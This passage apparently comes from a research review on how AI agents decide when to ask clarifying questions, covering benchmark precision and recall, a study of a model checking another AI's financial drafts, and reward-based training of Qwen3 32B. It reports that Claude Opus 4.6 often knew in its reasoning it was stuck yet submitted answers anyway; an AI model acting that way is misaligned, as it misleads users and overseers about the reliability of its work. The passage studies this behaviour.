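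The models also wasted about half of their questions or more. An agent whose only fault was excessive caution would resolve most of the gaps but ask many needless questions, while one that was only overconfident would ask few needless questions but leave many gaps unresolved. Making both mistakes suggests that the models are poor at ranking when a question is most needed, which changing the threshold for asking can't fix. The precision figures may be somewhat too low, however, because a real person would often answer a vague question helpfully instead of calling it irrelevant.

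Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to follow the task's requirements, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of p would not have helped in those cases. Newer models have since replaced all four models.

The benchmark doesn't vary the stakes, so it can't show whether agents ask more when a mistake would be more serious. Pochampally's pairs of cases that differ in stakes gave no consistent result. There is better evidence that a model can respond to the chance of error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial drafts by another AI model. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes for looking up a line and 10 hours for missing an error, so checking every line was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. The model checked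 more as the stated error rate rose, and its behaviour changed near that threshold. But in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, even though partial checks would have been useful. The test also involved looking up facts rather than interrupting a person.

Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that didn't. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Precision and recall rose on new tasks, and training on database queries also improved the model's questions about code.

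Under these rewards, a useful question in a task with four gaps adds 0.55 in total and a useless one subtracts 0.1, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a gap. That threshold is the same whether the gap concerns the wording of a warning message or the deletion of a customer's records. An agent would need training tasks in which the penalty for a mistake varies to learn to adjust how often it asks to the stakes.
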